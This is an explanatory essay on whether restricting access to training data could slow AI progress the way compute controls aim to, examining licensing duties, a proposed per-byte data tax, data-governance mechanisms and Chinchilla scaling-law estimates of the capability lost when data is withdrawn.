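# Can restricting access to training data slow AI progress as compute controls aim to?

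## Training data, the ways access is restricted, and compute controls

Compute controls limit who may buy, rent or use large amounts of advanced computing hardware. The United States has applied them to chip exports to China since October 2022, and some researchers want to use them to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) generally. AI models also need training data, meaning the text, images, records, tasks and feedback they learn from. A government can withhold chips from a developer, but it is less clear that anyone can withhold data to the same effect, because data is easy to copy and a rule that makes it harder to get may mainly protect the companies that already hold it.

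### The inputs to an AI model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into compute, data and algorithms. Algorithms are the code and methods that define the model's architecture and training procedure, and so determine which calculations take place. Compute carries out those calculations on the data. Skilled people produce all three inputs and run the training.

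"Compute" can mean either the hardware or the number of arithmetic operations the hardware performs in training a particular model, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They liken the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled. Similarly, "data" can mean the stock a developer holds or the part of it used to train a given model, and a rule can apply to holding the data or to training on it.

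Developers train models on different data at different stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes these stages for a family of six open models. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. Four of the six models share a pre-training corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data (data produced by a model or program) for this stage. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents, worked reasoning and records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

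Post-training shapes what the model does and how well it does it. The largest K2-Horizon model attempts tasks in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scores the result, and the training procedure reinforces whatever succeeded. A final round uses demonstrations to close the remaining gaps. Post-training uses little data compared with pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, another open model family, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training, 150 billion in mid-training and 45 billion in post-training, which is under one percent of the pre-training total. A restriction that touches very few tokens could therefore still cover most of what a developer uses in post-training.

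The sources of this material are partly on the public record, since the European Union's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the main kinds:

- Crawled web text. OpenAI used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and pages that its own crawler, GPTBot, collected.
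- Licensed and private archives. Partnerships with other organisations can include access to archives and metadata that the partners do not publish, and third parties supplied further private datasets.
- Platform user data. OpenAI may train on what individuals type into products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their settings.
- Expert-made tasks. Experienced professionals created examples of the knowledge work that the model should assist with.
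- Outputs of other models. OpenAI generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and with specialised models, some of them from third parties.

Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* gives a similar list for the company's Claude models. It adds physical texts and non-public datasets obtained from businesses.

### Forms of restriction

A data restriction is any law, contract, platform rule or technical block that stops a developer from obtaining data or from training on it. Most of these restrictions were not originally meant to govern AI.

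- Privacy law gives people rights over information about themselves. Anthropic publishes instructions for making a privacy request about personal data that its training material may contain, for example data from public websites.
- Copyright law lets the owner of a work object to its use. In the European Union it permits text and data mining under conditions, and owners can reserve their rights; the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the training summaries partly as a way for them to judge whether developers kept to those conditions.
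- Platform rules decide what happens to users' data. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records a change in September 2025: Anthropic had trained on chats only if users switched the setting on, and the new terms allowed training unless users switched it off.
- Crawler blocks act on collection. A website can put instructions in a file called robots.txt that tell GPTBot to stay away, and OpenAI designs the crawler to obey them.
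- Controls on sale would act on the trade in datasets. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, propose that data vendors verify the identity of developers who request certain datasets and disclose it to the government.
- Filtering by the developer removes data that it already has. OpenAI screens for illegal content with keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files.

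Developers often choose to filter training data for quality or safety. Filtering counts as a restriction here when a law or contract requires it, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose for malicious and harmful content.

Blocking crawlers or restricting data sales can keep data from a developer that does not yet have it, but neither affects copies a developer already has. Privacy law, copyright and compulsory filtering can in principle apply to those copies too. How well any of these restrictions works against an unwilling developer depends on enforcement and, for copyright, on the courts.

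### What compute controls are meant to do

The official aim of the American chip rules is fairly narrow. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers the rules, states in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that their purpose is to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. Sastry and colleagues describe the method as slowing an adversary's technological progress by denying the adversary the most advanced compute.

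A compute threshold covers models whose training took more than a set number of operations. The law requires developers of those models to report on them or test them, but the threshold does not by itself deny anyone access to anything. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold for most models at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU's AI Act has its own threshold. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that regulators use any such threshold as a filter to identify models for closer scrutiny.

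Other proposals aim to control how fast the whole field advances. Sastry and colleagues discuss, without endorsing it, a legal limit on the number of AI chips that manufacturers may make each year. This would cap the compute available for AI and slow its growth, but it would also make chips more expensive and reduce investment in factories. They also consider a government "compute reserve" that would buy up the leading chips and release them at a chosen rate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a global "Compute Pause Button", a system of technical, tracking and legal measures that could stop dangerous training runs by cutting off the hardware. All these schemes use compute controls as a capability lever, a policy that changes how fast AI systems gain abilities or which abilities they gain.

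Doubts about compute controls are one reason to consider restricting data. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that larger training runs bring diminishing returns, so developers with little capital may come close to the leaders. Restricting total compute may therefore not stop frontier capability from spreading. The paper mentions data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as other possible targets for regulation.

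Hausenloy and colleagues argue that whoever controls access to training data can hold back rapid scaling, if good data is scarce and adding compute without it brings diminishing returns. They argue that the data a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the compute spent on it, and estimates current in 2024 suggested that developers could use up the suitable public data sometime between 2026 and 2032. The argument depends on whether data is really scarce, which depends on how well synthetic data and other substitutes work. It also depends on whether access can be controlled, and Hausenloy and colleagues list several properties of data that make this difficult.

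### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues attribute the feasibility of governing compute to four properties, and they rate the other inputs on the same scale.

| Property | Meaning | Compute | Data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Outsiders can notice who has it or uses it | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | A holder can keep others from using it | High | Medium | Low |
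| Quantifiability | Regulators can measure and verify the amount | High | Medium | Medium |
| Supply chain concentration | A few suppliers control essential steps in production | High | Low | Medium |

The physical difference between compute and training data is plainest in how easily each can be detected. The AI supercomputers that Sastry and colleagues describe contain tens of thousands of chips, draw up to dozens of megawatts and sit in buildings that can cover several football fields. Satellite images reveal most large data centers, although an owner might hide one underground, and the images do not show what calculations run inside. The pre-training text of Olmo 3, at four bytes per token, comes to 23.7 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives.

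Outsiders therefore depend on what developers disclose about their data, and even compulsory disclosure is coarse. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a developer reports the size of its data by choosing among three very broad ranges for each type of content. It need not list individual works, and it must name private datasets from third parties only if their use is already public knowledge. OpenAI selected "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text and named none of its private datasets. The Commission gained the power to enforce the disclosure duty on 2 August 2026. That month, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin reported that it had assessed 39 summaries and that 20 were still missing, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The researchers found some of the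 published summaries only by accident.

Excludability is the ability to keep others from using something. Someone who has a chip can disconnect it, and a cloud company can cut off a customer. The holder of a dataset has similar control only until the data gets out. After that, anyone can copy it, and the copies remain even if the original is taken down. This is known as the "copy problem". Societies then rely on intellectual property rights, contracts and criminal law, which Sastry and colleagues consider far from perfectly effective, especially across borders. They cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

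Regulators can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Pistillo and colleagues add that a developer can estimate a training run's total operations beforehand and a regulator can verify the total afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relies on compute being measurable when it caps shipments of certain chips to China as a share of US sales.

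Data can also be counted, in tokens or bytes, which explains its middling mark, but the count is a poor guide to what a model gains. A thousand tokens of forum chatter count the same as a thousand tokens of a task that a specialist wrote and checked. The size of a token also varies. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a smaller vocabulary than the others in its family, so the same text breaks into more tokens. A cap of five trillion tokens would mean different things to different developers, and one of them might meet it by discarding its worst material.

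A few companies dominate several stages of the supply chain for advanced chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, in 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML manufactured. NVIDIA had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPU design. A government that can influence one of these companies can influence the whole supply. Training data, by contrast, comes from everyone who posts, films, publishes or keeps records. Hausenloy and colleagues trace it from these sources through aggregators such as Common Crawl to developers and vendors. Fewer organizations operate at these later stages, but a developer that loses one supplier of ordinary web text can usually find another.

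The high ratings for compute describe what governments could do more than what they do now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the contrast between compute and training data, but notes that existing policies assume, without demonstrating, that their hardware controls are technically feasible.

### Rivalry, and data that stays private

Economists distinguish excludability from rivalry. A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others. Chips are rival because each chip can be in only one data center at a time, and while it runs one developer's calculations it cannot run anyone else's. Data is non-rival because a developer can copy a dataset without taking it away from anyone who already has it.

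The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on 7.1 trillion tokens. All the pre-training and mid-training data came from collections that others had documented and made public. Much of the web text, mathematics and code came from datasets released by the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA still has the data, and other developers can use the same files.

Because data is non-rival, a government that blocks one source of a dataset does not set a developer back if the developer can still reach another copy. A buyer denied a shipment of 10,000 chips, by contrast, has to replace them with chips that would have gone to someone else. A data restriction therefore has to cover every accessible copy or take effect before the first copy leaves. Copies also last, so a website that now blocks OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, does not delete what OpenAI has already collected. OpenAI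 dates its crawled material from about March 2013 to May 2026.

The contrast with chips weakens for data that one company holds and never publishes, such as logs of users' conversations, privately commissioned expert tasks and the internal records of businesses. Such data is still non-rival, since the holder could share it without losing it. But while it stays private, the holder can exclude others about as firmly as a chip's owner can, barring theft or a leak. Training data as a whole gets a low mark for supply chain concentration because it has countless suppliers, but the record of what people have asked a particular chatbot may have only one. Detection is harder for private data, however, because outsiders have no public copy to examine.

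### Slower capabilities and changed market power

Private data of this kind gives an advantage to incumbents, the established companies that usually have large data holdings. It therefore matters whether a data restriction slows capabilities, delaying when the best models gain new abilities, or changes market power, so that some developers fall behind others, fewer new companies enter, and those that remain can charge more. Sastry and colleagues make a similar distinction for compute, treating changes to the overall pace of AI progress and the redistribution of AI development among countries and companies as different uses of the same hardware controls.

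Suppose two developers both train on crawled web text, and one also runs a large social network. A new law stops both from crawling. The network's owner trains on its users' posts instead, but its rival has nothing comparable. If the owner's next model is as good as it would have been and arrives on schedule, the law has weakened the rival without slowing the frontier. Now suppose the law also covers the posts and neither company finds a substitute. Both companies' models arrive late or turn out worse, and the gap between the companies may hardly change.

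A restriction can also do both, delaying the best models while increasing the leader's advantage. The effect on capabilities is the difference between the best models that developers build under the restriction and those they would have built without it. The effect on market power can be measured by market shares, prices and the number of companies able to enter. If a small developer closes after losing access to a dataset, that is evidence about competition, but finding out whether the dataset would have improved the leading models requires a separate test.

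## How to state a data restriction so that it can be judged

Some people who worry about advanced AI have proposed slowing it by making training data harder to get or more expensive. They have suggested funding artists' lawsuits, taxing large training runs by the byte, and regulating companies that collect and sell data. None of these proposals describes the restriction in enough detail to estimate how much it would slow AI.

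### Making developers license their data

The licensing argument appeared in a 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed* argued that reducing AI capability would be worthwhile because gains in capability leave less time for safety research. It argued that companies trained language models on large amounts of unlicensed data, so requiring licenses would severely reduce the data available and make the models less capable.

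The author also suggested a way to get such a duty without new legislation. Some artists believed that OpenAI had violated their rights by training its image generator, DALL-E 2, on their work, but lawsuits in the United States are expensive. A donor could pay for a strong case, as the investor Peter Thiel did in a suit against the publisher Gawker, and make a binding precedent more likely. Another user asked *How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data* in December 2022, and a reply suggested also using European privacy law, under which people could ask what data an AI system holds about them and then ask for that data to be deleted.

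Most replies to the licensing post were skeptical. American copyright law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use", especially when the use is transformative, turning the work into something different. One reply argued that training would probably qualify, because it only slightly adjusts a giant matrix of numbers from which nobody can recover the original. An artist would also have to show that the model substitutes directly for the work, since ordinary competition does not count as harm. Others pointed out that downloading a pirated book infringes copyright whatever the developer does with it afterwards.

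Courts have since taken up both points. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, a federal judge considered training on books separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated copies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. In September 2026, the first American appeals court to rule on whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the developer, Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. The developer, a startup called ROSS Intelligence, had trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos, whose writers had copied from the summaries in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, relied on the fact that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. The judge called the dispute "an ordinary copyright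 case" and noted that the search engine was not generative AI.

The lawsuits that the LessWrong author wanted to fund have been filed, but they have not set the general precedent. *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026) counted over 100 cases by copyright owners against AI companies by June 2026, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counted eight more that month. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) noted in November 2026 that American courts had still not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work.

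Even a clear victory for copyright owners might remove little data, because an owner who wants payment will be content with a settlement that leaves the work in the training set. Kupferschmid, writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, presents licensing as a support for AI innovation. A donor who wants slower AI would gain only an increase in developers' costs from such a settlement.

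How much data a restriction removes depends heavily on what it requires of developers. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, examined LAION-5B, one of the largest public image datasets, and found clear licenses for unrestricted use on fewer than 0.01 percent of the images. A developer who had to discard everything else would lose nearly the whole dataset, and what remained would be severely biased. An opt-out rule would remove only the works whose creators objected, and the researchers consider it more practical and less distorting. They also discuss statutory licensing, in which the law grants permission in return for payment. That could leave all the images available to anyone able to pay.

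The effect of a restriction also depends on what developers would do next. A respondent to a similar question, *Are lawsuits against AGI companies extending AGI timelines?*, predicted that lawsuits would speed AI up very slightly by making simulated data a higher priority. The respondent compared AlphaGo, a Go program that learned partly from human games, with its stronger successor AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself. Go is a favorable case because its rules let a program generate endless games and determine who won each one, but most of what people write about has no such simulator. Still, developers now make much of their own data, as the K2 Team did with its 10 trillion synthetic tokens. A respondent to the licensing post worried that developers short of copyrighted text might turn instead to agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), which the respondent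 thought less benign.

### Taxing data by the byte

Joshua Sammet and William Wale proposed a "data tax" at a hackathon on policies for slowing progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. A flat fee per byte would also have applied to harmless work that uses a lot of data, such as medical imaging or counting the most common words on the internet. Because they expected AGI to need both very large models and very large datasets, they instead based the tax on the amount of data multiplied by the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training.

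In its simplest version the tax works like this:

Tax = Φ(P, D<sub>after</sub>) − Φ(P, D<sub>before</sub>), where Φ(P, D) = max(γ × P × D − cap, 0)

P is the number of parameters and D is the size of the training data in bytes. The rate γ is in dollars per parameter-byte and can differ between types of data. The cap is a threshold that exempts small models. Subtracting the charge on earlier data means that a developer pays the same total whether it trains in several steps or in a single run.

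To find a rate, Sammet and Wale set the cap at zero and assumed that the charge for ChatGPT should be $1 billion. They took ChatGPT to have 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text, so the rate is $1 billion divided by 175 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 45 × 10<sup>12</sup>, or about 1.27 × 10<sup>−16</sup> dollars per parameter-byte. They then applied this rate to a model that detects skin cancer in photographs. The table adds a hypothetical larger model.

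| Model | Parameters | Data | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, on the proposal's figures | 175 billion | 45 TB | $1 billion |
| Hypothetical large model | 1 trillion | 60 TB | $7.6 billion |
| Skin-cancer detector | 800,000 | 7.2 GB | $0.73 |

Sixty terabytes is about 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each, or roughly two-thirds of the shared K2-Horizon corpus. The $7.6 billion tax would far exceed the direct cost of training. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive single run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. But the tax looks much smaller relative to a leading company's whole budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The tax on one run a year would be about 19 percent of that.

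Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. If the company paid the tax entirely out of that budget, growth at the same pace would make up the loss in about eight weeks. This calculation is crude because it measures spending, not capability, but it suggests that a tax designed to be prohibitive for ChatGPT might only briefly delay a leading developer today. Sammet and Wale did expect regulators to keep adjusting the rate. The tax would be much harder for a smaller developer to pay. The Chinese company MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute over a year, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), and the tax would be more than fifty times that.

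Despite its name, the tax is also close to a tax on compute. It is charged on parameters times bytes, and by a common rule of thumb, a single pass through the data takes about six operations per parameter per token, or about one and a half per parameter-byte. The trillion-parameter model would therefore need about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just under the threshold in President Biden's executive order. The main difference from a compute tax is that the formula counts the size of the dataset, so a developer could train on the same text repeatedly without paying more. Sammet and Wale also wanted to check compliance through compute, by having GPU servers log who trained which network and on how much data.

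### Objections to the tax

One critic replied that the tax is a poor analogy to a carbon tax. A thousand motorists cause roughly a thousand times the harm of one, but the first company to train a more powerful model adds far more risk than those that later match it, and the formula charges them all alike. The critic suggested a levy only near the frontier, for example on models with at least 30 percent of the current leader's parameters. Since perhaps fewer than five companies could win a race to AGI, the critic thought requiring permission from an international body would be better still. Someone in the discussion thanked the critic and did not contest the argument.

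Denain and Wu's figures strengthen the objection. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The data tax would apply only lightly to experimental training runs. An experiment with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data would incur a hundredth of the full tax. Generating synthetic data would not be taxed, because it is not training. Much of the work that finds new methods would therefore be nearly untaxed, while a follower who already knew which methods worked would still face the full tax on its final run.

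Another critic doubted that the tax could be enforced, because a developer can move its training to servers in a permissive country and carbon taxes have never spread worldwide. Sammet and Wale had proposed that the tax be supervised by an international organization modeled on the World Trade Organization or the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. They suggested it could also negotiate how to redistribute the proceeds, which might give poorer countries a reason to join. They did not explain why a country hoping to attract AI companies would join.

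The same critic suggested that developers could train parts of a large model separately and combine them. Ten models, each with a tenth of the parameters and trained on a separate tenth of the data, would together be taxed a tenth as much as the large model. The reply was that this might not produce an AGI-level system, because a model probably has to be large during training to learn complex functions.

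Sammet and Wale themselves raised the problem that existing models can't be taxed retroactively. Suppose a company had already trained a trillion-parameter model on 60 terabytes before the tax began. Adding five terabytes would cost it about $635 million, while a newcomer training the same model from scratch would owe about $8.3 billion. They answered that AI research was already very unequal and that governments could use the revenue to narrow the gap. That might compensate those who lose out, but the older models would remain in use.

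### Controlling access to prevent uncontrolled scaling

Hausenloy and colleagues argue more broadly that policymakers should control access to data so that AI does not scale faster than society can manage the risks. They also argue that data governance can act earlier than tests of finished models and more precisely than compute controls, which limit how much a developer can train but not what the model learns. They concede five difficulties and match each to one of their five main mechanisms.

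| Mechanism | How it would work | Difficulty it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Canary tokens | People who publish dangerous material put unique strings in it and register them. Developers must search their data for the strings and exclude whatever contains them. | Replicability, or the copy problem. |
| Mandatory filtering | Developers run automated checks to remove malicious or harmful content before training. | Vulnerability: attackers can plant harmful material where developers will collect it. |
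| Mandatory reporting | Large developers and vendors disclose their datasets to an auditor. | Non-excludability. |
| Data security | Developers and vendors guard datasets, and the algorithms that generate synthetic data, as closely as they guard finished models. | Non-rivalry. |
| Know-your-customer rules | Vendors identify their buyers to the government. | Obfuscatability: people can store and move data without outsiders noticing. |

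They would introduce the mechanisms in three phases. Canary tokens would first show how much unauthorized data developers use. Reporting and know-your-customer rules would come second. In the third phase, governments would require filtering and stronger security, but only if necessary.

None of the five mechanisms limits the total amount of data a developer may use. Filtering removes data only because of its content, so a developer could replace a deleted page on pathogens with a page on another subject. Reporting lets a regulator know how large a dataset is but doesn't limit its size. The mechanisms could help a government enforce a limit, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose one, so they offer no policy that acts on their argument about scaling.

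They also acknowledge that substitutes could undermine the whole approach. They argue that a model prevented from learning a dangerous ability should not be able to generate data that teaches it, but an unregulated model could generate that data for other models. Developers can also produce synthetic data in secret. If new architectures learn from less data, a dangerous dataset may become small enough to assemble without anyone noticing.

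### What a testable proposal must specify

"Require licenses" and "control access" can each describe rules with opposite effects. Supporters of a rule have to answer seven questions before anyone can estimate what it would do.

1. Which data does it cover? The definition has to settle whether a model's outputs count when the model learned from restricted data. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, apparently to train its own models.
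2. Which training stage does it cover? Limits on volume barely affect post-training. At the data tax's original rate, post-training a trillion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, the amount used for Olmo 3, would add only about $23 million.
3. Which developers must comply? A rule can apply according to where a company has its headquarters, where it trains or where it sells. A rule based on sales is the hardest to escape by moving servers, at least for a company that wants the market.
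4. From what date? A long notice period gives developers time to collect the data before the rule takes effect.
5. For how long? *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint* distinguishes a stock of data, compiled once, from a flow that keeps renewing. The owner of a stock loses its leverage when the training run ends. Ukraine lets American partners train on its drone footage without taking the files away, and footage from 2023 is less useful against the electronic warfare of 2025. Cutting off such a flow would do more damage the longer it lasted.
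6. Does it cover copies and models that already exist? Exempting copies turns a ban on data into a ban on new data. Exempting models lets their owners keep selling them and may let them generate training data for successors.
7. What slowdown would count as success? The answer should be a length of time, for particular abilities, compared with a forecast made without the rule. The number of tokens removed will not do, because developers might lose many tokens without any delay.

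The next table lists answers to these questions for two rules, a broad licensing duty and a ban on selling expert-made data abroad. The dates and thresholds are illustrative.

| Question | Broad licensing duty | Ban on selling expert-made data abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All copyrighted text, images, audio, video and code, unless the owner has agreed to training | Tasks, worked solutions and graded answers that vendors pay professionals to make |
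| Training stage | Every stage, but mostly pre-training | Mostly post-training |
| Developers | Anyone selling a model in the country that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train | Companies based in listed countries, with their subsidiaries and agents |
| Start | Training runs that begin after January 1, 2028 | Deliveries from the day of the announcement, including those under existing contracts |
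| Duration | Permanent, with a review after five years | Two years, renewable |
| Existing copies and models | Developers must license or delete old copies; models already on sale are exempt | Neither is covered |
| Success | The best models reach chosen test scores at least six months later than forecast | The listed countries' best models fall at least three months further behind on the work the experts taught |

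How strict the licensing duty is depends largely on whether it covers old copies. If it exempted them, OpenAI could keep using its thirteen years of crawled web text without a license. Covering them would make the duty far stricter, but regulators would need a way to find them. The exemption for models already on sale leaves another gap unless the duty also specifies whether developers may train new models on those models' outputs.

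The exception "unless the owner has agreed" also means that the rule might only raise the price of data, not remove it. If most owners sold licenses cheaply, the largest developers could pay and release their models on schedule. A forecast of a six-month delay therefore requires estimates of both how much of the training set is copyrighted and how many owners would refuse to license their work.

The export ban covers far less data and cannot recall what vendors have already delivered, so it depends on foreign developers needing new tasks as their models improve. Vendors would have to know who their customers really are, and the know-your-customer rules of Hausenloy and colleagues would help with this. The ban also has a different target, the gap in AI capability between countries, so it could meet its test even if American developers released better models as quickly as before. Someone who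 wants AI as a whole to slow down would judge that result a failure.

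## How to estimate the capability lost when data is withdrawn

To forecast how long a data restriction would delay the best models, researchers must estimate how much worse a model becomes without part of its training data. They can calculate this from a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data, or they can train models with and without the data and compare them. The formula works for a model of any size, but it treats every token alike, so it can't show which data matters. Experiments can, though most public ones use models far smaller than the leading commercial models.

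### The Chinchilla scaling law

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

The best-known formula for it comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this equation to the final losses:

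L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

In the Chinchilla scaling law, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The law is named after a model that the researchers trained to test their conclusions.

- E is 1.69. This is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. More data or computing does not reduce it.
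- A/N<sup>α</sup>, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D<sup>β</sup>, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, is the extra loss that comes from learning from a limited sample of text. A data restriction acts on this term.

Halving the data multiplies the data term by 2<sup>0.28</sup>, or about 1.21, however much data the developer starts with. The term is already small for a developer with a huge corpus, so that developer's loss rises by less in absolute terms than that of a developer with little data.

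### Halving the data of a trillion-parameter model

One example is the hypothetical trillion-parameter model from the data tax, trained on 15 trillion tokens with about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is a realistic size for a leading model. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's loss figures.

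With the 2022 constants, the predicted loss is

L = 1.69 + 0.0338 + 0.0840 = 1.808

where 0.0338 is the size term and 0.0840 is the data term. If a restriction halves the data, the data term rises to 0.1020 and the loss rises by about 0.018. In other words, the probability that the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 1.8 percent, taking a geometric average.

The developer could make up for this with a larger model. The size term would have to fall by the same 0.018, from 0.0338 to 0.0158, which requires multiplying the number of parameters by (0.0338/0.0158)<sup>1/0.34</sup>, or about 9.3. Because the larger model would train on half as many tokens, training it would take about 4.7 times as much compute as the original run. Each use of the model would also cost more.

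Making the model larger can remove at most the whole size term, 0.0338. If the missing data adds more than that, even an infinitely large model would do worse than the original. With these constants, this happens once the developer has lost about 70 percent of the data.

Withdrawing a share s of the data adds (B/D<sup>β</sup>) × [(1 − s)<sup>−β</sup> − 1] to the loss. Withdrawing 8 percent of this model's data would add only 0.002.

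All these figures assume that the developer trains on the text once and does not replace the missing data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to training runs that never used up their corpus, so it does not describe repeated passes over the same text. Repeating the text, using ensembles and adding synthetic data could all reduce the loss of capability.

### How much the answer depends on the constants

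The published constants exaggerate the importance of data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the equation to 240 of the original results, which they recovered from a plot by reading each model's loss from the color of its point. They found that the 2022 paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term in the worked example by 16 percent. They also found that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, which one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed.

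Their refit gives L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains another set of constants, fitted to results on C4, a web corpus. The next table repeats the worked example with each set.

| Constants | Loss added by halving the data | Increase in model size needed to offset it | Increase in training compute | Share of data whose loss no model size can offset |
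|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 0.018 | 9.3 times | 4.7 times | More than 70% |
| 2022, before rounding | 0.016 | 6.1 times | 3.0 times | More than 75% |
| 2024 refit | 0.009 | 2.6 times | 1.3 times | More than 85% |
| 2023 fit to C4 | 0.009 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | More than 84% |

The refit is the better one to use because it matches the recovered results more closely and agrees with how Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla. They trained the model on 20 tokens per parameter, which is about the optimal ratio under the refit, whereas the optimum under their own fitted equation is about 70. Under the refit, replacing half the data with a larger model takes about 30 percent more computing, compared with nearly five times as much under the original equation.

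A developer might recover most of the lost capability without extra computing by spending the original budget on a model with two trillion parameters, trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. This model's loss would be only 0.002 higher than the original's with the refit constants, or 0.011 higher with the published ones.

Even the refit is uncertain at this scale. The standard error of B is more than half of B, and the example's model is about 60 times as large as the largest models Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the equation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla equation predicts losses less accurately the further it extrapolates in compute. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla equation mostly has larger errors than another formula. On the most distant predictions, its error was about six times the other formula's in one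 comparison and nearly equal in another.

The data term is especially hard to estimate. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so in most collections of training runs the size and data terms shrink together, which makes it hard to separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the equation to two different selections of runs trained on Wikipedia and got a value for A of about 4.3 million from one and 239 from the other. A data restriction leaves a large model with less text than usual, so estimating its effect requires constants from runs that varied size and data separately.

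### Better data does not always mean more access

The Chinchilla equation accounts for the number of training tokens but not their quality. In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers tried to measure how much pre-training progress has come from better data and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public corpus and a public training recipe, which covered the architecture, the optimizer and similar choices. They then trained models using combinations of recipe and corpus, with compute budgets of up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

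The experimenters gave the models ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because comparing loss would have been unfair between models trained on different corpora. They then calculated compute multipliers. A compute multiplier is the factor by which a better method or dataset reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. At the largest compute budget, the change from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus had a multiplier of 12.0, and the change in model recipe had a multiplier of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores.

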